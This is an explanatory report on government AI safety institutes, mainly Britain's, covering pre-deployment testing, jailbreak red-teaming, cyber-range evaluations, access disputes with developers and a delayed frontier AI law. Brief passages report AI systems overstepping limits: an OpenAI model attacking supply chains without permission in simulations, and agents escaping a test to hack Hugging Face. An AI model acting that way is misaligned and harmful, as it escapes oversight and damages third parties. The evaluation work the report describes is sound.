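# AI safety institutes and the pressure to put growth before regulation

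## What AI safety institutes are and what the dispute over growth is about

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan followed in February 2024. By the end of that year, nine countries and the European Union had joined an international network of such bodies.

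Most institutes have no power over the companies whose models they test. They test a model with the agreement of its developer, the company that trains it. During the same period, several of the governments that set up institutes delayed, narrowed or dropped laws that would have placed duties on developers, mostly citing growth, investment or competition with other countries. Some people see the institutes as groundwork for better rules later, while others see them as a substitute that lets governments avoid making rules at all.

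### Why governments wanted their own testers

Institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. General-purpose means that one and the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a journey. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit, uses the word in roughly this sense. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, quote the passage, which also takes in some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The line moves every time someone trains a better model, and nobody has an agreed way to draw it, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) points out. (The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent British research body, and it uses the term only because Britain's institute does.)

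The signatories at Bletchley worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems escaping human control. They also admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do. Until then, developers and a handful of nonprofit groups had done most of the testing. A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, and the evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that commercial incentives pushed companies towards measuring performance and failures that would embarrass them.

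Another reason to have a state do the testing is that judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing where would-be attackers currently get stuck, and much of that knowledge is secret. Britain's institute (UK AISI) makes this case in its October 2024 paper, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which also describes how the institute's tests work in practice.

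### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. To run one, an institute needs access to the model, which some developers have agreed to give although no law required it. Ahead of the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let UK AISI examine their newest models before release, and in August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

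The kind of access testers get matters as much as the promise of access. UK AISI wants the version of a model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch the safeguards on and off, train the model further on chosen tasks, and talk to the engineers who know it best. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to, and a user who gets around the refusal will then have the explanation. Testers therefore need to measure what the model can do separately from how reliably it refuses.

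Time is short, so the testers prepare before the model arrives. They write down the tasks, the scoring method and even the outline of the report, and have colleagues review them. Each company and exercise gets a code name, and staff see only what their role requires.

The tests differ by risk. For chemistry and biology, the model answers open-ended questions, and a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Testers calibrate these grades against scores from human graders. For cyber attacks, testers often set a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model, running as an agent with software tools, must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. For loss of control, they examine whether a system can carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that might limit human oversight. Specialists also probe the model by hand. Some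 studies measure how much the model helps by comparing people who use it for a task with people who have only an internet search.

UK AISI does not run everything on every model. It described three levels of effort, as an ideal it was still working towards:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If those suggest a relevant jump in a dangerous field, staff add one to two weeks of testing with some manual work.
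- A large jump, or a worrying result at the previous level, calls for several weeks of expert probing and perhaps a study with human participants.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the prompt or tools that bring it out. UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

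The findings go to the developer before release, which can then repair weak safeguards. The public learns less. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, told its members that the institute would keep its methods confidential and publish selected results, without proprietary or security-sensitive material. Some of the published results are still critical. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

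UK AISI did not certify models as safe after testing them, because it considered the science too young. The company still decides whether to release a model.

### The first institutes, and what has changed since

Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in October 2024 and found that they shared a basic design. Each was a government body built around technical staff. It had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, left the rest of AI policy to other departments, and had no regulatory powers. The institutes' work covered research, standards (turning testing methods into guidelines that others can follow) and cooperation with companies, academics and other governments. Evaluations were central to all of this work. But only Britain had published substantial evaluations by then, and Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development of its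 own. The researchers classed the EU's AI Office separately because it enforces a law as well as testing models.

Araujo and colleagues mostly count the lack of powers as an advantage. Without them, an institute can stay small and quick, avoid political fights, and get companies to cooperate more easily. They grant that putting expertise and regulatory power in one agency could produce technically sounder rules. But they suggest in passing that being part of government has probably helped institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses may face stronger enforcement later. They cite no case as evidence. If they are right, voluntary access depends partly on the threat of a law, and a government that gives up the law makes it harder for its own institute to negotiate access.

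The institutes' design has changed less than their names. Britain's institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The 2024 study had raised the possibility that a second wave of institutes, perhaps led by France, would give innovation more weight. The American institute, which now has "innovation" in its name, was part of the first wave.

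The British and American governments, which started this work, now test AI models more routinely, but companies still take part voluntarily. By April 2026 UK AISI had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June 2026 the US president ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. That scheme is voluntary too, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

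### The international network

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised joint work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and a larger third one whose results came out in July 2025. The list of participants in the third test includes every member except the United States. The test covered AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, in nine languages, and looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest pass rates on the fraud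 and leakage tasks were about 60 to 70%, reached by only a few combinations of model and risk, compared with a high of roughly 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. The gap is less serious than it looks, because *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by mishandling its tools. The organisers cared more about the method than the scores, and they did find a problem with the method, since the language models that served as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about a quarter of cases.

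In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was a renewed focus on keeping the science of measurement up to date with the technology. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, describes US aims differently. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists innovation, American values and countering authoritarian influence. In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It advises outside evaluators on choosing and running automated tests, but leaves out attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, studies of human uplift and the interpretation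 of results, which are the harder parts of an institute's work on a dangerous model. The guidance also opens with trust and "confident adoption", where the 2024 statement referred to minimising harm, although that statement also covered opportunities at length.

### The dispute over growth

Those who want governments to hold off on binding rules argue first that the science is unsettled. A law that requires safety testing has to say which tests count, and experts have not agreed on that. In February 2026, more than two years after the Bletchley summit, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed as unresolved whether evaluators should begin from a theory of how harm would occur, and how they should test a whole product rather than the model inside it. If a parliament had written the tests of 2024 into law, it might have set standards for chatbots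 just as developers were turning to agents. A poor standard is also harder to remove from a law than from a guideline.

There is also an economic argument against regulating early. Rules cost money to follow, so a country that adopts them early may lose developers and investors to one that does not. Araujo and colleagues found the complaint that a focus on safety harms competitiveness mainly among American interest groups, which were concerned about competition from China. They found similar worries in Europe about the EU's AI Act. On this view, an institute is useful because it produces evidence for better rules without deterring developers or investors in the meantime. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, likewise wants evaluation science and longer-term standards to advance in parallel.

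The opposing case is that a safety institute can tell a developer about an alarming test result but cannot stop it from releasing the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to a drug trial in which the company sets the standards and the regulator cannot refuse approval. In May 2024 it complained that, according to press reports, three of the four leading developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had asked for. (UK AISI denied those reports, as Araujo and colleagues note.) Even companies that cooperated usually let testers only send prompts to the model, without seeing the training data, and the public version might differ from the one tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a law with powers to compel access and block unsafe releases, perhaps with a levy on industry to help pay for it.

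Araujo and colleagues also report, without endorsing it, a political worry that a friendly, voluntary arrangement may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. Ministers can point to the institute when asked what they are doing about AI, and delay legislation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that current evaluations are easy to game and provide little information about safety in real use, yet it calls for the power to stop releases based on them. It defends this by arguing that the power has to come first. It says drug regulators can insist on good trials because nothing reaches the market without their consent, and that testers without such power will keep using methods that suit companies. Much of the disagreement is about this order, since opponents think that good methods have to come first and that using the power with bad ones does damage.

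The two proposed powers could be granted separately, however. A legal right to examine a model requires much less mature science than a right to forbid its release, so the immaturity of the tests is a weak argument against the first power, though a better one against the second. People on the cautious side can also accept that testing can help growth. The British government itself argues that public trust speeds up adoption and brings jobs.

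### Four questions for each country

Governments have combined institutes and rules in quite different ways, and the names they chose are a poor guide. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. What has the government told its institute to do?
2. What can the institute compel a developer to do, and what depends on the developer's consent?
3. What became of the binding rules the government proposed or passed, and what reason did it give?
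4. What did developers ask for, and what did they get?

A government can do what AI developers want without being influenced by them. If it drops a bill they disliked, it may have given way to them, but it may also have weighed the costs and come to the same view, worried about a rival country, or found that it lacked the votes. Developers also disagree among themselves, so nearly any outcome will please some of them. Regulatory capture means that an industry's influence has bent policy to its benefit at the public's expense. Showing this takes more specific evidence than a favorable outcome, such as a clause that changed after a private request or a concession that nobody outside the industry had sought. It matters just as much whether the government ever refused developers something they badly wanted.

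## Britain's institute, from AI safety to AI security

Britain's institute was the first of its kind and is still the best funded. A Conservative government founded it in November 2023, when officials were most worried about AI, and a Labour government renamed it fifteen months later in an announcement that was largely about economic growth. Neither government gave it power over the companies whose models it tests, and in September 2026 one of those companies withheld an important model from the institute.

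### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. ("Foundation model" was then the usual term for a large general-purpose model that other products build on.) A month earlier, his government had published a white paper on AI regulation that prioritised innovation. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister at the time, later told a House of Lords committee that the white paper's tone, though not its content, had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety". He also accepted that the government's emphasis had since moved towards safety.

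The heads of the companies that the institute would test probably helped persuade Sunak, then prime minister, that he needed it. During 2023 he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and he recalls them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 traces the institute back to this meeting. Their influence did not spare the companies scrutiny, since Sunak argued that the institute was needed because they could not "be left to mark their own homework".

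The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce later that year. On 26 October Sunak announced a more permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, and on 2 November, as the Bletchley summit ended, the government published a paper on the institute's functions and scope. That day, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a Lords committee that the state needed such a body because some tests required secret knowledge, companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and governments would not regulate the technology well until they understood it better.

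The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2 November 2023) set out the institute's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test models, carry out research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. It was not a regulator, would not decide what regulation should require, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

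Growth was already part of the plan in 2023. Ministers expected that safer AI would lead more people and businesses to adopt it, and that Britain would gain from becoming a centre for safety research. But in early 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should turn towards opportunity, or Britain would fall behind its competitors. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the same committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. The committee therefore wanted more weight on growth but was also suspicious of the large developers.

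### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute.

Three days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About sixty countries signed it, but the United States also refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Kyle's new name for the institute is consistent with that explanation, but also with a wish to stay close to the new Trump administration. Kyle did not mention Britain's refusal in the announcement or in what he sent to Parliament ten days later, so his own account does not help to decide between the two explanations.

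The main differences between the two mandates are these:

| Matter | Founding paper, November 2023 | Announcement and follow-up, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | One of four testing priorities | The centre of the institute's work |
| Crime | Cyber crime, as one kind of misuse | A new criminal misuse team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse images |
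| Bias and discrimination | Part of a testing priority called "societal impacts" | Outside the institute's focus |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the listed priorities | Outside the institute's focus |
| Loss of human control over AI | A testing priority | Missing from the press release, present in Kyle's letter to MPs |
| Named partners | Mostly research bodies and civil society | Mostly defence, intelligence and policing bodies |
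| Power over developers | None | None |

Kyle said in the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) went further and claimed the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

This claim is wrong about the institute's 2023 mandate. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test for, and suggested that the institute might build tools to look for bias in training data. The claim is more plausible as a description of the staff's actual work. The tests that the institute described in October 2024, four months before the renaming, dealt with chemistry and biology, cyber attacks and loss of control. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said at the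 time that security had been the focus from the start.

The institute continued its work on loss of control. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse, and that the country must not ignore this. A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), cited the institute's research on loss of control in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question about preparing for it. The institute also kept some of its work on social effects, and in 2025 it published a study that found chatbots could shift people's political opinions.

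The government clearly gave up testing frontier models for bias. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports new technical and social remedies for discrimination. The assurance work covers ways for organisations to check the AI systems they use, and is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. As Kyle described them, neither gives a government tester access to a frontier model before its release, so they do not replace the testing promised in the 2023 paper.

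Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one that anyone can download and run. The founding paper had already covered open models, so the instruction changed the emphasis more than the scope.

Kyle framed the new institute very differently, as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". He argued that security would build public confidence, which would lead to wider use of AI and then to growth. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic, which the government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated. The two sides would look at how AI could improve public services and help scientists, and Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how government agencies could use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The government said it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies.

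The agreement gave the government a second interest in Anthropic. One part of the state would test the company's models for dangers while another sought its help with public services and growth. The two roles could conflict, but there is no sign that the agreement led the institute to soften a test, and the institute's most alarming result of the next eighteen months concerned an Anthropic model.

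### Money and staff

The published totals for the institute's funding look inconsistent. A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in September 2026 reported that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that the institute's annual budget is about £66 million. In May, The New York Times had reported a total of £360 million. In October, the government promised another £120 million ahead of its own annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

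The £360 million is probably a running total since 2023. The £240 million from 2025 would be the largest part, and the £100 million that the original taskforce started with would account for most of the rest. The £240 million and the £120 million promised in October also add up to £360 million, but that figure was published five months before the October promise, so it cannot be their sum. The £240 million is too large to be one year's money, since at £66 million a year it would last a little over three and a half years. If the October money is entirely new, the total since 2023 is about £480 million, but the effect on the annual budget is unclear without knowing how many years the new money has to cover.

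The institute had roughly 100 staff in May 2026 and more than 100 technical staff alone by September. They come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including the developers whose models they test. Salaries below senior leadership go up to £145,000 a year, and many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining.

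So the institute's budget did not shrink when its name changed. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, a small fraction of the British figure. In October 2026 the government justified the extra money on economic grounds, arguing that Britain would get the benefits of AI only if businesses and public services could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. On this reasoning, spending on safety helps growth. This argument is easier to accept than one for legal duties because the spending costs developers nothing.

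### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of exercise. One is the "capture the flag" task, in which the model searches for a hidden piece of text. These tasks vary in difficulty, and until April 2025 no model had solved any at the expert level. But each task tests one skill in isolation. A real attack on a company requires dozens of steps in the right order, across several machines, and an attacker who is good at each step separately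 may still lose track of the overall plan.

The second exercise tests this. The institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control. It estimated that human experts would need around 20 hours to complete them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The testers count how many steps a model completes and how much text it processes, since a model that can process more text can try more things. Counting steps lets them see whether a new model gets further than an old one, even if neither finishes the attack.

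Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished in 6 out of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete the institute's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. The figures come from the institute's own account, quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

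By a standard calculation, six successes in ten attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%, so the result shows that the model can do the task but gives only a rough idea of how reliably. The simulations were also easier than many real targets. A model that can take over a network without active defences may do worse against one with a competent security team. After the May results, the institute was already building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

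People argued publicly about whether Mythos was such a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out the sceptical view that Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In UK AISI's May tests, however, the newer Mythos did better than GPT-5.5. A government tester is useful in such disputes because, unlike Anthropic, it has no commercial interest in people believing that Mythos is uniquely powerful.

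The government used the result quickly. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister warned company bosses in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI was starting to do work that had previously required rare criminal expertise. They cited the institute's judgement that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", and its estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months until recently. They advised boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse their response to an attack and consider insurance, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

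All of that advice went to the possible victims of an attack. The letter placed no requirements on Anthropic, which had voluntarily restricted access to the model.

### Whether developers changed anything

The best evidence that the institute changes what developers do concerns safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks these safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. In a written answer of 27 March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models.

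The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing, described how long its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. This took minutes at first and much longer with later models, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*. Staff could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. When the report came out, Computer Weekly quoted Narayan as saying that the government was working directly with developers to find and fix flaws before people used the systems widely.

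It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the institute. Developers have their own security teams and want to avoid news reports that their chatbot explained how to make a weapon. Most of the testimony also comes from the institute's staff and from ministers, who have an interest in its success, and the institute keeps much of its research private. Davies's account is still credible, because a company that has given testers access and received a list of flaws has little reason not to fix the easy ones.

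A British test may have contributed to a developer's decision to hold back a model, but the public evidence does not show it. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and had used that access to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not claim that Anthropic had postponed anything as a result. The clearest recent case of a developer holding a model back is OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, told MPs in October that the company had found that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, meaning that its behaviour did not match what its makers intended. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety,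 MPs told* quotes him presenting the decision as proof of OpenAI's own seriousness, without crediting the institute.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

As early as May 2024, the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, in a security trade magazine. Wired-Gov reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused access. The obstacle then was companies' reluctance, but by 2026 the American government had become an obstacle too.

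In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after an Amazon researcher found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including Americans. Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted American firms and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). British officials took notice, and by August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, had ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to the newest models.

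The dispute itself began on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI, although it had given access to similar organisations in the United States. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold it. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, describes the suspicion as unconfirmed. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

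On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report in the House of Commons. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it might also help solve them. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks' as Anthropic expert says tech 'could kill all humans'* reported a fuller reply from a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

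The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a more specific explanation in a letter to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. He added that the institute talked to Anthropic and other companies every day and had long-standing arrangements to test their models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the passage at length. On this account, Anthropic had not singled out the British testers. But this was hardly reassuring, because it meant the institute's record and good relations with the company had not earned it an exception.

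On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard.

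The official's claim is a little hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month. They are compatible if the policy concerns the order of testing and the Americans had finished testing Astra before the British began. Such a policy could also explain what happened to Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed that.

The news came at a bad moment for Burnham, who was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, proposing a leading role for UK AISI in international AI safety and presenting Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. His government played down the effect of the request, saying that the institute still worked closely with the US government and with leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could deal with these risks alone.

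On 12 October Narayan announced a partial resolution. In a speech at Imperial College London, he said that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", and that ministers had spent several weeks talking to the US government and the developers to keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He named one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September. Any test of Opus 5.5 that started in October would have come weeks after its public release. Asked how secure the access was, Narayan said, according to The Indian Express, that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that the institute would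 be able to test the latest models.

Before 2026, critics of voluntary access mostly worried that a company would refuse. The autumn showed that a willing company may still not supply its model because its own government has asked it to wait. A British law compelling access would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the White House had asked it to wait. Britain could ban the sale of any model that its institute had not tested, but if Washington then refused to allow the model's release, British businesses would go without it, and a government committed to growth would find that hard to defend. Officials were already worried about the economic damage if Britain fell behind in access to new models.

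A legal power still has some value. The White House asked for a delay, and a company under a legal duty in Britain has a reason to press its own government to keep the delay short. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can comply with the American request and tell the British to wait.

### Answering to Parliament

The institute publishes only part of its work, and no court or regulator oversees its tests, so Parliament is one of the few places where outsiders can question it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained that the business committee had asked in July for a meeting and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne told de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament, and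 asked for a reply by 15 September.

The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, alongside senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists them last in the session, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained why safety concerns had led them to leave, and then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The complaint was about slowness, and the hearing dealt with it. Byrne did not allege that the institute had refused to appear or had withheld findings that MPs asked for, either of which would have been more serious.

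On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) she asks whether the government still thinks voluntary commitments are enough. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

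The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute's work as invaluable. It concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It lists the lack of a legal power to examine models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, but acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. An earlier plan for a bill would have made testing compulsory. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

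## Britain's promised law on frontier AI

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won by a large majority, but by the start of December 2026 it had not put such a bill to Parliament. Ministers postponed the bill and later planned a broader one, and their public explanation also changed.

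The pledge, quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), was narrow. It covered a few companies, most of them American, and left alone the many British businesses that only use AI. But the government already sounded less certain in its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024. In the speech, which opens a session of Parliament and sets out the laws ministers want to pass in it, the King said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

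Ministers at that stage wanted a short bill requiring the makers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to submit them to UK AISI for testing, according to *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a June 2025 report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Leading developers had already promised this access voluntarily, so the bill would mainly have made their promises binding. The reported plan covered only testing and did not include a power to block a model's release.

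### The reasons for the delays

In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. Unnamed Labour figures told the paper that ministers wanted to stay in line with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Officially, the government was still committed to legislation and was refining its proposals before a public consultation. Mediafax reported the same two motives in June.

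The reported motives are plausible, but no minister has confirmed them in public, and two articles that repeat the same account are not independent evidence. The timing fits, since Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration that same month. In September 2026 Darren Jones, who had been a minister under Keir Starmer, said that Britain's special access to American models through UK AISI was part of the reason the government would want to stay aligned with Washington. He was explaining why Britain had not joined an international initiative and did not mention the bill, but his remark shows that a former cabinet member saw access to models as a reason to avoid annoying the Americans.

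By June 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, which meant 2026 at the earliest. The bill would also cover copyright. The government was in a bitter dispute with musicians and writers over whether AI companies could train models on their work unless the creators opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush opposed the opt-out plan, and the House of Lords voted to make companies disclose which protected material they used. Kyle rejected the disclosure requirement but promised economic and technical assessments and a cross-party group of parliamentarians on the issue.

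The June delay is better sourced than the February one, because the wider bill was Kyle's own stated plan and the copyright dispute took place in public. It is harder to say whether copyright was the real reason for waiting. A minister who wanted compulsory testing soon could have passed the short bill first and dealt with copyright separately. Instead, a measure affecting a handful of companies had to wait until a dispute between two large industries was settled. Kyle may have feared that Parliament would add copyright to any AI bill anyway, which was reasonable given how the Lords had just voted.

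Kyle left the technology department in September 2025 and Liz Kendall replaced him. *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, in the business newspaper City AM, noted that ministers had repeated their commitment at London Tech Week in June but had apparently not published a consultation. A consultation takes little effort and commits a government to very little. If the proposals had only needed more work, ministers would probably have asked for comments on them at some point in fourteen months.

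In December more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by ControlAI for stricter rules on the most powerful systems. The group wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual work. Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry), a former minister who had spoken for the Conservatives' lighter approach in 2023, wanted binding international rules. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported the technology department's reply that existing regulators already covered AI and that their framework could keep up with the technology. This implied that the country did not need the law Labour had promised, whereas ministers had previously said only that it would take longer.

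The department's reply works reasonably well for AI products. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator can look at how a bank uses a chatbot. It works badly for the companies covered by the manifesto pledge, because no British regulator has the job of examining a frontier model before its release. UK AISI is the only public body that does this work, and it has no regulatory powers.

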